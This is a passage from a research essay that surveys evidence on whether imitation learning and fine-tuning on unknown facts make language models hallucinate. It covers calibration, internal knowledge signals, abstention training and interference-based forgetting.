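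Their remedy, ADVISOR, has the student imitate the teacher where it can and use RL elsewhere. The network has an extra output trained only by imitation. Where that output closely matches the teacher, the student could evidently have worked out the teacher's choice from what it sees, so ADVISOR gives imitation more weight. Where they disagree, it gives reward more weight. In the door game, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, while pure imitation lost 0.59 and pure RL earned nothing. In a navigation task set in realistic 3D buildings, ADVISOR reached the goal 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for RL. In another, which required finding an object, plain RL did slightly better, succeeding 31.6% of the time to ADVISOR's 29.9%.

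Schulman proposed much the same division of labor for language models. A developer could estimate the gap from the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's answer, without a list of what the model has learned. But an answer can also be improbable because the demonstrator chose unusual words, and a measure that didn't separate wording from content would send many harmless examples to RL. Weihs and colleagues did not test any language tasks, and they name natural language as an area for further work.

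### Building on a guess

A guess about the station does more damage if the model then treats it as evidence, as the model did in the two-box game that Ortega and colleagues describe. The arithmetic behind that mistake is worth following. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what happens next. An onlooker who watches an expert should update as follows:

$$P(\theta \mid a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a).$$

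The middle factor is there because the expert knew $\theta$, so the expert's choice of action is evidence about it. When the model chooses the action without knowing $\theta$, its choice provides no such evidence and the factor should disappear, but a model trained only to predict expert behavior keeps it.

The simulation uses five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Correct reasoning lowers the probability that machine 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. If the model instead treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert's choice of machine 3 would be stronger evidence than one loss. In the first of three simulated runs with this error, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won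 five times, although machine 1 was the best. Another run also settled on a wrong machine. When the model didn't count its own choices as evidence, all three runs had moved mostly to machine 1 by the end.

In a language model, the effect is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts and large when it does not. Ortega and colleagues add that training a model on a corpus containing its own output will confirm its errors.

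One proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. An expert who knows $\theta$ then shows what they would have done at that point, and the model receives a larger penalty for assigning the expert's choice a lower probability. Because the history consists of the model's own actions, the model learns not to treat them as evidence about $\theta$. This method requires an expert who can respond during training. Recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough, even if they contain every possible sequence, because they don't show what the expert, knowing the same hidden facts, would have done after the model's mistake.

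Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, turn this into guarantees about performance over long tasks. The hidden information they consider stays fixed throughout a task, and the learner can gradually infer it from what happens. They study off-policy methods, such as behavior cloning, which learn from the expert's recorded path, and on-policy methods, which learn from the situations the learner's own actions lead to.

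For on-policy methods with access to the expert, they prove that the average shortfall in reward over a very long task is at most the learner's remaining error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. If the error shrinks to zero, the learner eventually does as well as the expert. The bound for behavior cloning adds up the errors from the whole task, including the early ones made before the learner had any clues. For some tasks, the actual loss is about as large as that sum. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) later derived these results as a special case of a theory that lets the hidden information change during the task.

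In experiments, Swamy and colleagues gave both kinds of learner a choice of five options, with noisy feedback after each choice. In some settings, the clone picked an option at random and kept repeating it, which they call latching, so it was right one time in five even after 2,000 rounds. A slight change in the amount of noise could switch a clone from success to failure, while the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. They also trained a simulated robot to run by imitating an expert that knew the target speed. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made it run worse, because it could now copy its own past actions. DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert gives the correct action for situations the learner itself reaches, did not decline sharply.

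These remedies help keep a model from defending its guesses, but they do much less to prevent the guesses. The slot machine player learns from each try, so guessing is a sensible way to explore. Ortega and colleagues show that their corrected model still begins by drawing a hypothesis from its beliefs and acting on it, a well-known exploration strategy called Thompson sampling. But someone who asks a language model when a station opened usually gives no feedback and uses the first answer. In Swamy and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact is not identifiable, and no amount of on-policy imitation will reveal it. An expert who knows the year would also never give the model an example of answering "I don't know."

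### A teacher that differs only in what it has seen

A demonstrator usually differs from the model in ability and style as well as knowledge, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a failure. A recent training method, on-policy self-distillation, comes close to isolating the difference in knowledge. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra material, such as a worked solution. The student attempts the problem and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this method in mathematics, describes the teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

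Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how the extra information changes a teacher's wording. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted ten words that tend to mark doubt or rechecking, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". Without help, the model used 182.5 of these words per answer and scored 30%. When the prompt held a full solution, it used 8.8 and scored 98%. When the prompt held only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning behind it, the model used 159.8.

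They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the informed answers lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered the score on an easier set of problems from 92.2% to 65.5%. The same model had written both sets of answers. However, the informed answers were about one-sixth as long, so the drop may be due as much to missing working as to missing expressions of doubt. Still, the result is close to what the theory predicts for a student that copies the manner of someone who has already seen the solution. The experiment tested mathematical reasoning, where a model can recover from a bad start, and does not show that the same thing happens with facts.

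On-policy training is not always better than behavior cloning. *PAST* (2026) describes a task in which a string of digits is correct if it is all zeros or all ones. A teacher with access to one hidden random digit repeats it every time and always succeeds. The student writes random digits, and the teacher labels each position with the hidden digit. Averaged over the hidden digit's two possible values, the labels are half zeros and half ones at every position, which matches what the student already does. Exact imitation therefore teaches it nothing, and with ten digits it succeeds about once in 500 tries. Plain behavior cloning on the teacher's finished strings would do better, because the student would learn to pick a first digit at random and repeat it, which solves this task even though repeating an arbitrary first choice is a fault with slot machines.

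The remedies for language models again limit imitation to what the student can use. When Hossain and colleagues resumed a small model's failed attempts partway through, 77% reached the right answer with the solution provided, compared with 37% without it. For attempts that had already succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. They therefore applied the teacher's guidance only to successful attempts. In the largest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, this raised average scores by about three points over the usual method. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead trains the teacher to earn reward while staying close to what the uninformed student would do. In the station example, such a teacher would be penalized for stating a year to which the student assigns a low probability, so the developers would not need to know in advance which facts the student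 lacks.

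## Can a language model tell what it knows?

Both halves of Schulman's argument assume that a model's internal state differs between a fact it has stored and one it would have to guess. Without that difference, training could make the model answer more or less often, but it could not teach the model to ignore internal signs that it was guessing, because there would be none.

RL also needs the model to be able to tell its knowledge from its guesses. Take the earlier model that knows 60 of 100 answers, and suppose that it cannot tell them apart and that all its guesses are wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining scores 0. Answering everything earns 20 points, so RL teaches the model to answer everything. If a wrong answer loses 2 points instead, answering everything loses 20 points, and RL teaches the model never to answer. A model that could tell its knowledge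 from its guesses would earn 60 points under either rule. Without that ability, Gao's diagnosis would still hold, because a clone would copy the demonstrator's confidence anyway, but the cure would not work.

Researchers have looked for signs of whether a model knows an answer in its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a question), in the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and in what it writes when asked whether it knows. Good evidence in one of these places does not guarantee good evidence in the others.

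### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), published nine months before Schulman's lecture, reports tests on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right. Showing the model several of its own attempts helped further on short answers, but less on programs and worked solutions.

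They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, then trained an extra output to predict the share that was right. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

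| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions transferred only partly to new tasks, where they were often poorly calibrated. Training also adjusted the whole network, so the scores show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of that ability it had before training.

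The model might also have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text. The models predicted their own success somewhat better than each other's, but the evidence for self-knowledge was modest. A sense of general difficulty would help a model abstain from questions about obscure railway stations, but it would not help the model recognize the one obscure station it had read about.

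One result from the same work poses a problem for abstention. When the team replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and examples in the prompt didn't fix this. The model was much better at comparing concrete answers than at rejecting them all.

### Features for familiar names

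Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether a model knows about a given name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

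The best of these features worked across all four types of name. One that responded to unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined to answer about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

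The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat fine-tuning, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. This is the best support for Schulman's view that pretraining supplies the signal and fine-tuning determines how the model uses it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can produce a wrong answer, because recognizing a name is only a rough guide to knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were partly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

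### Calibrated probabilities

A model's probabilities can also indicate whether it knows an answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated by this measure, although nobody had trained them to be.

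The proposed explanation starts from the pretraining objective. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its favored answer in those cases, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. But to make this adjustment, the model must predict how often it would give each answer before it starts writing. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when the model can do this, but doesn't guarantee it when the model must reason first. In the tests, calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step, and also after instruction tuning with RL.

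Calibration alone would not let a model avoid errors without also withholding many right answers, since it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values, which measure that separation, and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and that share would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

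Long answers are harder still. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the reviewed figures were only 0.68 to 0.72. The model may know some of a biography's dozens of claims and guess others, so one confidence score for the whole text would be a poor guide to any single claim.

### Asking the model directly

A model's written statements about its knowledge are the least reliable of these sources. When Ferrando's team asked the chat models whether they were sure they knew a name, the models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, though their activations distinguished known names from unknown ones. Strengthening the known-name feature pushed the answer further towards "yes", so the signal does affect the reply, but only weakly.

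*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of a model denying knowledge it had and claiming knowledge it lacked. The model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After training for consistency, the model responded the same way to both wordings in these examples.

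Training can improve how well a model's words reflect its uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first trains the model's numerical confidence scores to match its internal uncertainty, then edits its answers to express that uncertainty in ordinary language. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that models have some ability to monitor themselves, but with substantial gaps. Poor self-reports are less of a problem for Schulman's argument than a missing internal signal of uncertainty would be, because he expected training to supply the right wording.

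### Errors that look like recall

The signal is weakest when a model has learned a false association. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together. The computation behind this error closely resembles the one behind the true statement that he worked in Chicago.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated association-driven errors from plain guesses in two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. They blocked each model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Detectors based on Llama's internal states or confidence distinguished plain guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For association-driven errors,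 the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

The same difference limited how well training could teach models to decline questions. When the researchers trained models to decline the questions that produced plain guesses, the models declined 82% of test questions of that kind, compared with 33% for association-driven errors.

Schulman's argument is mainly about plain guesses, which made up 84% of Llama's errors in this dataset. The share was lower for the most popular subjects, where 34% of all answers were plain guesses and 14% were association-driven errors. About three in ten errors on those subjects were therefore association-driven, the kind that is harder to prevent. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. Abstaining or hedging doesn't help if nothing in the model marks the answer as doubtful.

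### Knowledge that models hold but do not express

So far "knowing" has meant answering correctly, but models also store facts that they fail to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it never came up. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher.

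One study compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe detected 40% more knowledge on average than the best probability-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

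For example, Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. It gave "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing, yet the probe ranked both above every wrong answer. So the model's activations contained information that its output didn't reflect. But the probe only scored answers it was given, which is easier than finding them. Its success also doesn't show that fine-tuning could make the model use that information when it writes.

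Larger models fail in a similar way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. The fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, covering two wordings and both directions. For instance, the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

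Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also had more trouble with reversed questions, though they could recognize the right answer in a multiple-choice list.

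Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that these and other reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this to the extra tokens, which let the network do more computation, and to writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. The facts came from Wikipedia, so these results do not extend to a private person's birthday. They also measure whether a model can answer, not whether it can tell beforehand that it will.

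### Between known and unknown

In Schulman's two film questions, the graph either has a link or doesn't. Many facts fall in between. A model may produce the right answer in three attempts out of ten, or only after reasoning, or only when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the in-between names, so the clean separation they found is between names at the two ends of the scale.

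This makes the effect of copying harder to predict. If the model has stored the name of the Han Solo film but can't recall it, training on the right answer might make the fact easier to recall instead of teaching the model to guess. The developer can't find out whether the model knows a fact just by asking it directly, because it may be able to recall the fact only when given time to reason.

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends less on a sharp boundary between knowing and not knowing. If a model gets a fact right 40% of the time, it receives a mixture of rewards and penalties, and the scoring rule determines whether an attempt is worthwhile. The model therefore needs an estimate of its chance of being right. The claim that behavior cloning teaches hallucination is harder to test, because researchers who fine-tune a model on "unknown" facts must first decide how low that chance has to be for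 a fact to count as unknown.

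## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know could cause errors in two ways. The model might start guessing when it has no answer, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted, or it might forget answers it used to get right. Researchers have called both results hallucination, but the best-known experiments mostly measured forgetting.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

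In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture of Gao, Schulman and Goldberg. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions built from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is located.

They first sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered questions about them. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, and as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right all ten times. It was "maybe known" if the most probable answer was right only some of the time, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% highly known. This bears out half of claim 2, since an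 ordinary set of correct answers contained many facts the model lacked. It also shows that developers can find those facts with enough computation, though sorting this dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model.

The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had already stored. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example and its test accuracy had fallen, and it fell further when more of the examples were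 unknown.

A simple equation fitted these results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should cost about four points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

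The slow learning supports claim 1, at least for short fine-tuning. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model something about how to use what it had stored, which also supports the claim. Training on maybe-known facts gave better overall accuracy than training on highly known ones, because the model got better at recalling other maybe-known facts. It answered 69.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts.

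The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for claim 3, because a model that had merely learned to answer every question would still get the facts it knew right. When the team trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test facts, which it had reliably recalled before training, dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues proposed that the model had learned a stronger habit, which was to answer without using its stored knowledge at all. Their main evidence was that, as the model learned unknown facts, its accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from training, though less steeply. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

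Another experiment replaced the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know". When training was stopped at the best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Longer training no longer reduced that accuracy, although the model answered slightly fewer questions. However, it got only about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. These results fit Schulman's argument, but forgetting could also explain them, because the relabeled examples gave the model no new facts to store.

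Models can forget facts even when they are fine-tuned without unknown examples. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two models only on maybe-known facts. Afterwards, about 21% of the facts classed as highly known for Qwen2-7B had dropped out of that category, as had about 14% for Llama 3 8B. Some of this was chance, because the categories depend on random samples, but a repeat test without fine-tuning suggested that much of it came from training.

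### Guesses follow the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions the model could not answer. They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the separate answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. The best single response to all of them is

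$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For behavior cloning, this is the average of the demonstrators' answers to unfamiliar questions. It resembles the averaged demonstrator $\bar D$, except that it lumps every unfamiliar question together. Kang and colleagues called it a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

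"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both of the resulting models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread, while the second's moved towards B and C.

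A trivia experiment compared three models. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third saw just as many "I don't know" examples, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

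This is better evidence for claim 3 than the accuracy losses. The test questions were ones the model couldn't answer, and the training sets differed only in their answers. Forgetting old facts would not explain why a model guesses B and C, or why the placement of "I don't know" matters so much. The results also support claim 4, because a model needs some internal sign of familiarity to treat the two groups of questions differently. The comparison shows that unfamiliar examples shape what a model does when it lacks an answer. However, it included no model trained on familiar questions alone, so it doesn't show that training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions makes a model guess more than it otherwise would.

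The pattern also appears outside imitation. Kang and colleagues trained models with RL, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters scores −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0. Reward models' scores for unfamiliar answers also depended on the unfamiliar examples in their training set. If those examples were all correct answers, the models scored other unfamiliar answers as correct.

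### Known and unknown claims in the same answer

Chatbots often write long answers that mix known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) varied that mixture in real instruction data. The researchers took answers that volunteers had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset, and split each one into separate claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen 3 4B answered each question twice before fine-tuning on this data. A claim counted as known if Qwen's answers matched it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

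The team then built three training sets in which 100%, 50% or 0% of the factual claims were known. All three had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training | Abstentions | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
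| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The number of abstentions is the most informative result for the cloning argument. All three models had seen 302 demonstrations of abstaining, but adding unknown claims to the other answers almost stopped them from abstaining. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because a model that had forgotten facts but still abstained when it lacked an answer would abstain more often.

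The 100% model's higher share of supported claims also comes partly from its abstentions, because a model that skips the people it knows least about is left with easier biographies. The 100% model was more reliable, but it left out about 1,600 true claims that the 50% model made.

The way the team built the training sets partly explains why the 50% and 0% settings barely differ, even if unknown claims do the harm. From each answer, they kept the largest random selection of claims with the right share of known ones. Suppose an answer contained six known claims and two unknown ones. The 100% version would keep the six known claims, the 50% version two of each kind, and the 0% version only the two unknown claims. The 50% and 0% versions would therefore train the model on the same unknown claims. Unknown claims were rarer than known ones overall, so this probably happened often.

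A model can fit every example in the 100% set by stating what it knows and otherwise abstaining. This rule also stops fitting well before 0%, because in the 50% set any answer that keeps its known claims has just as many unknown ones. Abstentions had already fallen from 214 to 13 in the 50% set, so they had little room to fall further.

The supported share also doesn't show how many claims each model made. The totals imply that the 50% model made about 6,500 unsupported claims and the 0% model about 5,700, but the 0% model made fewer supported claims too. Its training answers were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims, compared with 13.8 at 50% and 16.5 at 100%, and the team did not control for this. Shorter answers may have offset some of the harm from losing the known claims. A test with 90% known claims would be more informative about ordinary training data than one with none.

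The same flat pattern appeared on a second test covering a wider range of subjects, with supported shares of 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. But the experiment used only one model and one dataset, and relied on automatic fact-checking.

### Does full fine-tuning solve the problem?

Some readers of Goldberg's essay objected that full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, would simply store the new facts. One called full fine-tuning "essentially pre-training" and assumed that pretraining doesn't teach a model to make things up.

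Goldberg's distinction between memorizing and generalizing suggests a reply, which another reader illustrated with country populations. Training a model on the populations of some countries, even if it updates all the weights, doesn't teach it the populations of the others. The model can only generalize the habit of giving a figure.

The objectors were right that full fine-tuning can store new facts. PaLM 2-S eventually learned every example in its training set, so claim 1 is false as a strict limit on what fine-tuning can do. But storing new facts does not keep a model from guessing about others. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that already abstained on questions about unfamiliar subjects. The training data was either invented facts or news from after the models' original training data ended. When the team updated all the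 weights, both models learned the new facts perfectly. But when the team asked them questions with no verifiable answer, human judges found no appropriate abstentions in any of the six cases.

For example, before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it wasn't aware of any death that Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. (Farrell, a cardinal, had announced the death of Pope Francis.) After full fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered that Farrell had announced the death of a 14-year-old boy. The objector had also wondered whether LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, would do better. It did only slightly better, with abstention rates between 0% and 15%.

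These results concern facts that the models never knew, which is what Schulman's argument is about. But the main comparison did not include a model fine-tuned in the same way on known facts. The models might have stopped abstaining just because they were trained on many short answers and no abstentions.

Shen and colleagues recovered most of the lost abstentions with two changes to training. They froze 80% of the weights, and they added prompts in which an invented name replaced the real subject, penalizing the model for departing from its original responses to those prompts. Together, these changes raised abstention to at least 95%, and the models still learned the new facts. The original models usually abstained when asked about invented names, so the penalty may have worked as abstention demonstrations fitted to each model.

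The objector's assumption about pretraining also looks wrong. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first, the models learned only how common each answer was, such as the share of people born in each city. Once they began to learn facts about particular people, they also started making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. They were still less confident about those people than about familiar ones, so their confidence partly reflected what they didn't know. This fits Gao's view that pretraining is already a form of behavior cloning, since every biography came from a writer who had the facts.

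### New facts that interfere with old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation for the lost answers, that storing a new fact disturbs similar facts the model already holds. They compared this with two other explanations. They argued that if copying taught the model a general habit of answering without grounds, the damage should be about the same whatever the new facts looked like. If the model were running out of space, the damage should grow with the number of new facts.

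They first repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts in training, it stayed at about 96%. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell more, by about 21 points.

The key experiment used invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on what it already knew about real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Limited capacity would not explain the difference, since the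 model stored a million new facts in both cases.

The team then replaced one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers, which produced places that partly resembled real ones. They measured the resemblance inside the model before any fine-tuning, by comparing its internal representations of the invented places and real cities. After training on 10,000 new facts, forgetting followed that order:

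| Type of place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The choice of answers hardly affected forgetting: when the team replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, places with name-like names still caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, while identifiers caused about 4.

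Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation $k$, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. Learning that a new subject has the answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece also rises when someone asks about Milan, in proportion to how similar the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are. Enough of these small pushes can lift a wrong country above Italy. An identifier pushes just as hard but overlaps less with Milan. The equation predicts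 the order of the results but not their size.

The team's main remedy was self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on the full set while penalizing departures from the copy's predictions. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. In a further test, constraining only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, which suggests that preserving the ranking of plausible answers matters most.

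Another remedy was to keep the model from learning the new facts. In a language model, attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers hold much of the factual knowledge. When the team trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward layers caused the usual forgetting of old facts. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the team had to restrict training further, to a single type of matrix within the attention layers.

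The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. After five passes through 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the peak across all runs. Self-distillation limited the drop from that peak to 1.7 points.

Zucchet's team had also found signs of interference. When they fine-tuned their small models on facts about new people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned many of the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same behavior, so they attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers.

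Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change in attention instead. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. When every fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. Keeping some known examples of the same attribute made the drop in accuracy smaller, as did adding a few known facts near the end of training.

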